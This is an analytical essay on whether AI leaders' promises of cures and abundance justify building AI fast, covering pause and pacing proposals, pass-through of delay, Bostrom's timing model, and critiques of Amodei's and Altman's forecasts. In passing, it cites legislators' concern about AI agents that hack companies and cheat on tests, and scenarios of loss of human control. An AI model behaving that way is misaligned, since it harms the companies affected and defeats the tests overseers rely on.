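# AI developers' promises of abundance as an argument for building AI fast

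## The argument from promised benefits to speed

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have written that their technology could cure most diseases, greatly speed up economic growth, and provide expert help at very little cost. People who oppose slowing AI down often argue that if the benefits are that large, every month of delay means lives and money lost.

The companies include OpenAI (led by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk). All of them train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The same frontier model can write software, draft a contract and suggest an experiment, whereas a narrow tool such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does one job. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised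 chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research on stronger models, and research on safety. These uses compete for the same chips, and proposals to go slower differ largely in which use they would restrict.

### What going slower can mean

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. The best-known proposal is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute asked for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. It did not ask for a halt to other AI research or for the withdrawal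 of products already on sale. More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by the time the six months ran out, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Other proposed pauses would start or end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer stop certain research whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that its competitors be told the result. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts, the Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

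Pacing slows the improvement of AI capabilities without halting development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the word for a regime in which training continues, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them pursue the goals their developers intend) and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Gan takes several concrete versions from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. One requires a developer to reserve part of its compute for serving customers (70 percent in the group's example) and part for safety research that it publishes (25 percent), which leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models. Another requires developers to do their AI research with models nine months behind the frontier. A third caps the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may run, as judged by independent assessors, at 1 percent a month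 in the example. The term is not always used to exclude a halt, since the same group lists a temporary pause among its options for pacing. Pacing can also mean a longer delay than a pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, a far longer delay than a six-month pause would cause.

Ordinary regulation requires developers to do things such as assess risks, submit to tests or report accidents, but does not limit the speed of research. It may still slow a company down as a side effect, because tests take time. For example, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) defends such rules as a way to protect the public from AI agents that hack companies and cheat on tests. One bill can contain both ordinary regulation and pacing rules, which do limit speed. In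 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with the access of an employee) are ordinary regulation, while a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and a pace for the frontier as a whole are pacing rules. In the same essay, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Anyone who objects that "slowing down" AI development would lead to deaths has to say which policy they mean. A halt of several years might delay a medicine, but a requirement to report accidents probably would not.

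### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument from benefits to speed has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring a very large benefit.
2. Faster frontier development will bring that benefit sooner.
3. No cheaper route, such as narrow AI tools or reform of clinical trials, will bring it as soon.
4. The loss from waiting exceeds the risk that waiting would remove.

If all four hold, developers should not slow down. This argument often appears alongside a separate one about rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a moratorium by one country alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Only the delay to innovation concerns benefits. Amodei's three reasons against a pause also include both arguments: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and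 safe development is possible. The point about authoritarian states could justify speed even if AI cured no diseases, and it needs its own evidence.

The published visions mostly concern premise 1. The best-known claim is Amodei's, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10. Some readers doubt that he has justified even this premise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei keeps opening by asserting AI's great potential without arguing for it.

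Even if AI's benefits would be as large as developers promise, it doesn't follow that AI should be built fast. The harm from a delay depends on how much later people receive the benefits, which can't be inferred from the size of the benefits. Suppose a treatment will save a million lives a year once approved, but approval is waiting on a long safety study already under way. A better AI model that arrives a year earlier but can't shorten the study saves nobody, even if the treatment is as valuable as its promoters claim.

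### Pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a delay in frontier AI development that reappears as a delay in a given benefit. If a one-year delay at the frontier postpones a cure by three months, pass-through for that cure is 25 percent.

Suppose a cure needs a molecule that only a stronger model can design, and also a new way of measuring the disease in patients. On the fast schedule, hospitals have the measurement ready nine months after the molecule, so the measurement is the bottleneck, the step that sets the pace of the whole process. If the model comes a year late, the trial starts only three months later, because it would have had to wait nine months for the measurement anyway.

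Pass-through can be 100 percent even when clinical trials are slow. If a model designs a molecule that then needs an eight-year trial, getting the molecule a year late delays approval by a year. Long trials limit the total time AI can save, which is a separate quantity. Pass-through is lower when something else would have delayed the benefit anyway, or when researchers can reach the same result another way. It is zero where existing models already suffice and the remaining work is up to hospitals, factories or schools. It could even be negative if haste led to an accident that set the whole field back.

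A single figure therefore cannot cover all "the benefits of AI". A defender of premise 2 has to argue for each benefit separately, and the answer may be very different for a new class of drugs than for school tutoring.

Premise 3 also raises the question of what else could bring the same benefit forward. In his essay, Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months and thinks about two would have been enough. If he is right, changes to procedure alone could have saved seven months, without stronger AI. He also calls AlphaFold perhaps the most powerful existing example of AI transforming biology. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would not have restricted such tools. But he argues that the real gain will come from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments,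 which no narrow tool does. This argument has some force for discoveries that nobody yet knows how to make, but less for treatments that already exist and are waiting for a trial. Governments can also reform trials while letting frontier development continue, in which case premise 3 depends on how much faster frontier development would add once the reforms were in place.

### Weighing delay against risk

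The fullest defence of premise 4 is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who does not run an AI company. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, but the patient can die in the meantime.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. The launch then raises life expectancy if

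(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97 percent. This is a break-even point for an average and a poor guide to what anyone should accept: close to it, three people in a hundred would gain 1,400 years and the other 97 would die immediately. The threshold also leans heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would drop to a third.

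When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and safety improve with time, the best delay is often zero if the initial risk is low, and typically a single-digit number of years if it is higher. For many settings he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so his paper does not argue for maximum speed at every stage. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent.

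The model also shows that once the promised benefit is large, making the benefit in premise 1 even larger adds little to the argument for speed. Bostrom finds that the best launch date would hardly change if life after superintelligence were 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life today rather than modestly better. A larger benefit increases both what is lost by waiting and what would be lost in a catastrophe.

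Pass-through matters more. Bostrom has the death rate fall at the moment of launch, which in effect assumes pass-through of 100 percent. By a rough calculation from his figures, forty remaining years of life correspond to about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, then with full pass-through a year's wait is worthwhile when it brings the risk below about 18 percent. If that wait delays the cures by only three months, bringing the risk below about 19.5 percent is enough. The required improvement is then roughly a quarter as large, so a much less productive year of safety research would justify the wait.

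The argument also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and he acknowledges his own earlier finding that very long delays can be best if one also counts future generations and the delay lowers existential risk. *The standard case for delaying AI* disputes that reasoning for AI, because machines that displaced humanity might build their own civilisation, so the catastrophe would not necessarily destroy all future value. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent social planner accepts transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction at the moment of AI takeover is below 0.28 percent. That limit is about 350 times stricter than Bostrom's 97 percent, though both analyses allow that the benefits could be enormous. I think the gap comes mostly from values and modelling choices, so more evidence about cures would not close it.

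Premise 4 also needs an estimate of how much risk waiting would remove, and there is little evidence for one. In Gan's analysis, a pause stops the danger of training a stronger model but not the danger of the models already in use. Extra months therefore help mainly through the safety research that people do in them, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75 percent probability of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The probability falls to 8 percent if a developer first puts all its compute into safety, then repeats the normal path of development while still putting its spare compute into safety. This holds even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value in the first two years. These figures rest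 on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than data, and they include the value of the services customers buy but not of the cures that might follow. If the research is less productive, meeting the same safety limit could take years longer.

### Forecast, advocacy or commercial positioning

An abundance vision is a public account by an AI developer's leader of the large benefits to come. It can serve in this argument as a forecast, as advocacy or as commercial positioning. How much it supports premise 1 depends partly on which of these roles it plays, and a reader can check for each without guessing at the author's motives.

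A claim is a forecast if a reader can say today what would count against it, by when and under what conditions. Amodei's 2024 claim covers a period of 5 to 10 years that starts when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies. A disappointing decade therefore can't refute the claim until people agree that such AI has arrived. His wording of September 2026, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, is easier to check because the period ends in 2036, although "could" means that he would not strictly be wrong if the cures didn't arrive by then.

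A reader can identify advocacy by finding what the author requests and from whom, whether that is a law, a subsidy, a permit, or the absence of a rule. The request need not be for speed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that began with the dramatically better future AI could help create and then asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" presupposes that the technology is a good thing in need of a little extra care.

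Commercial positioning varies with the audience and serves sales, hiring or fundraising. One way to test for it is to compare a leader's statements to investors, legislators, customers and recruits. Changes of emphasis are ordinary, but a change in the dates or the stated risks, with no new evidence in between, is a much stronger sign. Amodei recognized the problem in 2024, when he said Anthropic had talked little about AI's benefits partly to avoid looking like a propagandist. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* is a useful comparison because it also opens with drug discovery and better diagnosis, though the government has no product to sell.

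One text can meet all three tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* contains a prediction about disease with a date attached, and a request that governments hold Anthropic's competitors to a commitment Anthropic has already made. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers also took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. He chose to take Amodei at his word, because one can find weaknesses in the proposal without doubting his sincerity.

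Sincerity does not settle which reading is right. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer. There is no need to doubt that he means what he says about cures. But a prediction can turn out right or wrong whether or not it is sincere, and a sincere one can still help a company get a law it wants or attract investors.

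## "Machines of Loving Grace" and the compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes what the world might look like if "everything goes right" with AI. He covers physical health, mental health, poverty, governance, and work. The medical predictions are the best known, but they depend on his more general view of how much faster things happen when more intelligence is available.

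### What powerful AI could and could not speed up

The essay assumes that powerful AI already exists. The AI Amodei has in mind can outdo Nobel Prize winners, work alone for weeks, and do anything a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and its millions of copies can take on separate tasks or collaborate. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he left timing aside.

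Amodei rejects two views of what would happen next. The first is that AI would build ever better AI and transform the world within days. He replies that experiments and hardware take time no matter who is in charge. He expects AI to help build stronger AI, but predicts in a footnote that this will matter less than people imagine, because limits other than intelligence will remain. By September 2026, he was citing AI's role in building stronger AI as a reason to slow down. The second view is that missing data and social obstacles hold progress back so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

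To find a position in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when someone adds more or better thinking and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can keep those returns low:

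- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even a far better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
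- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and misplaced fears hold back technologies that work, and he gives nuclear power as an example.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits weaken with time. For example, AI might develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help build the accelerator that supplies the missing data. Only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later, and he says the key question is how fast and in what order they weaken.

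### Where the factor of ten comes from

Amodei's argument about biology starts from his guess that the field makes about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries together drive more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease.

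He then argues that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, which powerful AI would in effect supply. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects often started out small and neglected, so large budgets were probably not what mattered most. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

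These reasons are suggestive, but they don't establish a number. A scientist who makes one great discovery tends to get a better laboratory and better students, so repeated success isn't due only to skill. The CRISPR delay is easy to see in hindsight, but nobody counts the other curious findings of the 1980s that led nowhere. If researchers spent part of those 25 years waiting for better sequencing, the field lacked a tool as well as an insight.

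Making discoveries ten times as fast also need not make overall progress ten times as fast. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress, roughly the least that Amodei's estimate allows, and everything else continues at its old speed. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, so 5 to 10 years would bring about 28 to 55 years of progress, not 50 to 100. Amodei gets the higher figure by saying that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the discoveries. That may be true over a century, but it is less obvious that laboratories and hospitals could absorb ten times as many discoveries within a decade.

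Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both are speed-ups of a hundredfold or more, but he doubts the first because some experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes a minimum time. If a cure needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year, no amount of intelligence will produce it in less than five years. But a thousand research teams could each work on a different cure during the same five years.

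In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) turned the idea of marginal returns to intelligence into a mathematical model. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. How fast a field advances on a fixed budget depends on what share of the tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the slow tasks hold up the rest. In the short run, a small improvement in AI speeds up research by the percentage improvement times the machines' share of research spending. If machines take 30 percent of the budget, a 10 percent improvement speeds up research by about 3 percent. As AI gets better, more of the budget goes to the people doing the remaining tasks, so further improvements matter less.

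It also follows from Jones' formula what a tenfold speed-up would require. Let γ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and suppose that they do them perfectly and at no cost. Compared with research by people alone, progress is faster by a factor of

(1 / (1 − γ))^(1 + 1/*b*),

where *b* is the strength of the bottlenecks (−θ in his notation). With the strongest possible bottlenecks the exponent is 1, and machines must do 90 percent of the tasks to give a factor of ten. With *b* = 1 the exponent is 2, and about 68 percent is enough. This is why it matters so much to Amodei's figure that AI should do nearly everything a biologist does, and not only analyse data. The model is generous in one respect, since it lets a laboratory speed up any human task by spending more on it. Money can't shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

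### The medical predictions

Amodei expects the following within 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, though he qualifies most of the items.

| Prediction | His reservation |
|---|---|
| Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out |
| Elimination of most cancer, with deaths and new cases down by perhaps 95 percent or more | Some rare and difficult cancers may persist |
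| Prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Better treatment of heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease and most other ailments | None in particular; he thinks most are easier than cancer |
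| Control over weight, appearance and reproduction | Access may be unequal |
| A doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |
| Cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain may be harder |

Each prediction combines an estimate of what human scientists would achieve without AI in the next 50 to 100 years with an estimate that AI could achieve the same in about a tenth of the time. Anyone can check the first estimate against past trends without having a view about AI.

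For cancer, Amodei notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades, and concludes that human science is on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. A century of such declines would cut the death rate by about 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100), which is arguably "most cancer" but less than his figure of 95 percent. At the same pace, a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years, and the fall after 50 years, the low end of his range, would be only 64 percent. The trend also covers only deaths, while his figure covers new cases too, and better treatment can reduce deaths without preventing new cases. The rest of the improvement would have to come from the new treatments he mentions, such as drugs that stop cancers in their infancy, which may work, but the trend is not evidence that they will.

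The lifespan prediction has a bigger problem, which is that a population's life expectancy can rise a great deal without anyone living to a greater age than before. If 40 percent of children die at birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 42, and preventing those deaths so that everyone lives to 70 raises it to 70. Once early deaths are rare, doubling life expectancy would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei says another doubling would be "on trend", since life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. He acknowledges that those gains came from preventing deaths, mostly in childhood, and that the new treatments would have to be different, but he argues that smooth long-run trends are often made up of very different advances.

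Other researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the trend can go on. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* cites an interview in which Olshansky, a public health professor, said he wished people would stop promising lives of 120 or 150 years. He gave the interview a few months before Amodei repeated the prediction at Davos and was not replying to him. Olshansky's long-standing opponent Vaupel gave the best reason for optimism. Ottsjo's *Here we go again* recounts his point that death rates among people over 80 have kept falling since the 1950s, so the gains no longer come only from saving children. Vaupel also saw no sign of a limit in the record life expectancy, which had risen in a straight line for more than 165 years. But a straight line adds the same number of years each century, and adding another 35 to Amodei's 75 gives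 110, well short of 150.

Amodei also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and turtles that live for 200 years. These examples suggest that biology doesn't rule out much longer lives, but they are little evidence that people could get them within a decade. He recognises that testing anti-ageing drugs would first require a reliable way to measure ageing early.

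### Objections from biology

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a long response to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that a superintelligence may not have enough biological knowledge to work with. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to try it. Even putting new DNA into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Living things also compensate for damage in ways that are hard to foresee. When researchers deleted the major gene Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. Many scientists hope to replace such experiments with a "virtual cell", a simulation that behaves like a real one, but building it would require a great many experiments.

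McCarty notes that Amodei names the same bottlenecks, and like Amodei he expects AI to speed up biology. The main difference is that McCarty thinks faster experiments and better data have to come first, whereas Amodei expects AI to help invent the faster experiments. Some of McCarty's suggestions fit Amodei's picture well. For instance, he proposes replacing the standard laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. A clever researcher with wide knowledge could think of many such substitutions. But McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. To find that kind of fault, an AI would need robots that can detect an oily film in a dish.

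Whether clinical trials could be much faster is also disputed. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small effect. With much better drugs, he thinks a trial programme could take about a year. After he suggested the same figure in a 2026 interview, Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo's example is the bone disease osteoporosis. Tests in rats predict the effect of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7 percent of final-stage trials succeed, against about 57.8 percent for all diseases. The trials still take three to five years and 10,000 to 16,000 participants, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone.

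A reader replying at Asimov Press objected that Amodei has something more extreme in mind, and that doctors would hardly need a 15-year cycle of studies if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy by every available measure after a few months. The statistics partly support this. By the usual formula, showing that a drug prevents 30 percent of fractures takes roughly 250 fractures, while showing that it prevents 90 percent takes fewer than ten. Osteoporosis doesn't refute Amodei's argument, because a high success rate is not the same as a large effect. But researchers would still need to look for side effects. They can be reasonably sure that a drug causes a particular harm in fewer than one patient in 1,000 only if about 3,000 people take it without that harm occurring. For diseases that develop over decades, they also need an early sign that the drug is working, and Teslo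 reports that qualifying one for osteoporosis took 12 years.

### Poverty, governance and work

Amodei is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent medicines, because economies involve many human constraints, including corruption. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. For economic growth, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent a year in the developing world, half from better, AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 would grow to only about $5,000 after five years and to $12,400, roughly China's level, after ten. Population growth would lower both figures, so reaching China's level would take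 at least ten years even in the dream scenario.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise world output by no more than 1 to 2 percent in total over a decade, according to Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. He assumes, based partly on research from 2023, that AI can do only about 5 percent of tasks more cheaply than workers can. Amodei's scenario assumes AI that outperforms nearly everyone, so neither forecast is much help in predicting the effects of the AI assumed in the other.

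A more general objection from economics predates the essay. Ramani and Wang, in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, build on William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that the parts of an economy that improve slowly come to limit its overall growth. If AI makes software nearly free but building a hospital takes as long as ever, hospitals account for more and more of the cost and delay. *The engineer as magus* applies this to the essay and finds Amodei too confident that AI can get around such bottlenecks. Amodei answers that intelligence removes many of them over time. That is plausible in the long run, but his timeline requires it to happen within a decade.

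In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, observe that Amodei mostly discusses faster research and never clearly argues that wide use of AI across the economy would produce rapid growth. They expect more growth from AI doing ordinary jobs. A summary of their case, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, cites historical evidence that research and development contributed only about a fifth of productivity growth. This is a good objection to treating research as the main source of economic growth. It matters less for the medical predictions, because the value of a cure for cancer to patients would far exceed its effect on output.

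Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He suggests it could also make legal decisions more consistent and help people get the public services they are entitled to, but calls these ideas "somewhat vague". On work, he expects people to stay useful for a while, because if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can grow until it keeps almost everyone employed. He thinks AI will eventually be too good and too cheap for this to last, and that society will need a new way of organising the economy. He says a universal basic income might be a small part of it, but doesn't claim to know the rest.

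### Does the essay argue for speed?

Amodei repeatedly warns readers not to take the details too seriously. He calls the predictions guesses, says the medical list is "not based on any rigorous methodology", and expects it to get details wrong. He would like experts in each field to write a better version. He also says it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' term for praising something one stands to profit from. Even so, he says he means the predictions sincerely. Amodei (2026) later described the essay, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as laying out a "dream" and giving people "something inspiring to fight for". It therefore seems best to read the list as his view of how large the benefits could be, and not as separate forecasts that all deserve equal weight.

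The essay does not use the benefits to argue for building AI faster. Amodei writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, because powerful market forces drive them, while the risks depend heavily on what people do. He gives this as a reason to spend most of his effort on the risks, so someone who accepts his reasoning and wants the cures would mainly try to prevent a disaster. This doesn't fully answer people who worry about delay, because something inevitable can still arrive a year later than it might have. Amodei doesn't estimate how much harm such a delay would do, or compare faster and slower schedules.

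In a footnote, however, Amodei expects a few readers to find his vision tame, and replies that the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

Amodei does call for speed in the section on governance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI by securing the supply chain, "scaling quickly", and keeping key resources such as chips from adversaries. But his reason is the danger of authoritarian states controlling AI, which is the separate argument about rivals. The coalition would share AI's benefits with other countries as an incentive to support its strategy.

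### When the clock starts

The 2024 essay counts its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas Amodei's September 2026 prediction about most major diseases counts them from publication. The two predictions agree if powerful AI had arrived by about September 2026 or was about to. The 2024 essay also says that, on an aggressive timeline, all of its medical predictions might come true 7 to 12 years after it was published, or between late 2031 and late 2036. That is almost exactly the period 5 to 10 years from September 2026.

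His other statements from 2026 put the arrival of powerful AI later. In January he thought it could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. The podcaster Patel introduced his interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*, by saying Amodei believed it was "just a few years away". In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the established trends continued for "only a year or two longer". If powerful AI arrives in mid-2027 or mid-2028, the original five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038. Cures by late 2031 would have to come within three or four years of powerful AI, not five.

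The September wording could still be right. Curing most major diseases is only part of the 2024 list, so it might take less time, and weaker AI may already be helping with the research. Amodei also wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, which may have led him to an earlier estimate.

It is hard to say whether powerful AI has arrived, because Amodei's definition covers so many abilities. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, credited Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. In the same post he called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. The definition includes both proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, so on this evidence AI had met one requirement and missed another. Novels may not matter much for curing diseases, but anyone who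 drops that requirement is starting from a different definition than the essay's.

People repeating the claim can easily lose its starting point, which is the arrival of the enabling technology. Gizmodo reports that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei guessed that AI could bring 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years "if we really get this AI stuff right", and suggested that the enabling technology might be two or three years away. Together, those figures put the full 100 years of progress 7 to 13 years away if that condition is met, but the article's headline had him claiming that AI will double human lifespans within a decade.

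When the predicted period starts also affects what the prediction implies about delay. If it starts when powerful AI arrives, each year of delay in building that AI delays the benefits by a year (a pass-through of 100 percent), unless researchers use the extra time to remove other bottlenecks. The September wording gives only calendar dates, so it is unclear whether they allow for the slower development that Amodei calls for in the same essay.

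## Sam Altman's essays and the case for more computing power

Sam Altman has been publishing accounts of AI's benefits for longer than Amodei has, and he usually asks for something in them. Altman (2021) asked for new taxes in *Moore's Law for Everything*, and for chips and energy in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Altman (2025) continued on his blog with *Three Observations*, *The Gentle Singularity* and *Abundant Intelligence*.

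| Essay | What Altman promises, and by when | What he asks for |
|---|---|---|
| *Moore's Law for Everything*, 16 March 2021 | Software that gives medical advice and reads legal documents within 5 years, does assembly-line work within 10, and makes scientific discoveries in the decades after that | Taxes on large companies and land, with the proceeds going to every adult |
| *The Intelligence Age*, 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days"; in time, a team of AI experts for everyone, a repaired climate and a space colony | Enough chips and energy to make computing cheap |
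| *Three Observations*, 9 February 2025 | By 2035, as much intellectual capacity for any one person as all of humanity had in 2025 | Growing investment, and openness to new ideas about inequality |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, 10 June 2025 | AI with novel insights, likely in 2026; robots doing real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027; abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | A solution to alignment, then cheap and widely shared superintelligence |
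| *Abundant Intelligence*, 23 September 2025 | With 10 gigawatts of computing, maybe a cure for cancer or a tutor for every student; no date | A "factory" that turns out a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week |

The dates for two of the predictions have already passed, and both predictions look correct. People were asking chatbots about contracts and symptoms well before March 2026, and a proof of a famous open problem, such as the one Zvi credited partly to Claude, is a novel insight by any ordinary standard. But both predictions are about what AI can do. Altman rarely puts a date on the claim that people will be better off, which is the one that matters for the argument about delay.

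### The 2021 essay and its taxes

Moore's law is the observation that chips become twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman imagined housing, food and education getting cheaper in the same way. Labour is a large part of what most things cost, he reasoned, so prices will fall if machines do the work. He also expected the wages of the people who used to do that work to fall, and power to move from workers to owners. He warned that without a change in policy most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021.

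Altman's remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. Altman started from $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed both would double over ten years, and subtracted 15 percent for the effect of the tax. A 2.5 percent tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 a year for each of 250 million adults, close to the $13,500 he gives.

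This figure does not depend on exceptional growth from AI, since by Altman's account US companies had on average at least doubled in value every decade for a century. However, he proposed that the tax reach its full rate only after the economy had grown by 50 percent, which had last taken 13 years. The economy would have to grow by an average of about 4.1 percent a year for the full dividend to be paid within ten years. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the record of a seminar, Altman discussed the essay as a tax proposal. In the essay, he did not ask for data centres or faster research, and he called the technological revolution unstoppable.

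### From prosperity to chips

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman argues that people can do more than their ancestors could because they inherit better tools and institutions, and he expects AI to add to this inheritance. He predicts that children will have tutors in any subject and language, healthcare will improve, and everyone will share in a prosperity that is hard to imagine today. He thinks this is close because deep learning, the method behind current AI, "got predictably better with scale", and developers kept spending more on it. He is confident that AI will keep improving and that people's lives will improve as a result.

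Altman's date for superintelligence, "a few thousand days" away, is loose. In *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)*, a Japanese blog post that reprints the essay, ouchaku (2024) takes the phrase to mean 5,000 days, which would end in 2038. It could also mean 2,000 days, which would end in March 2030.

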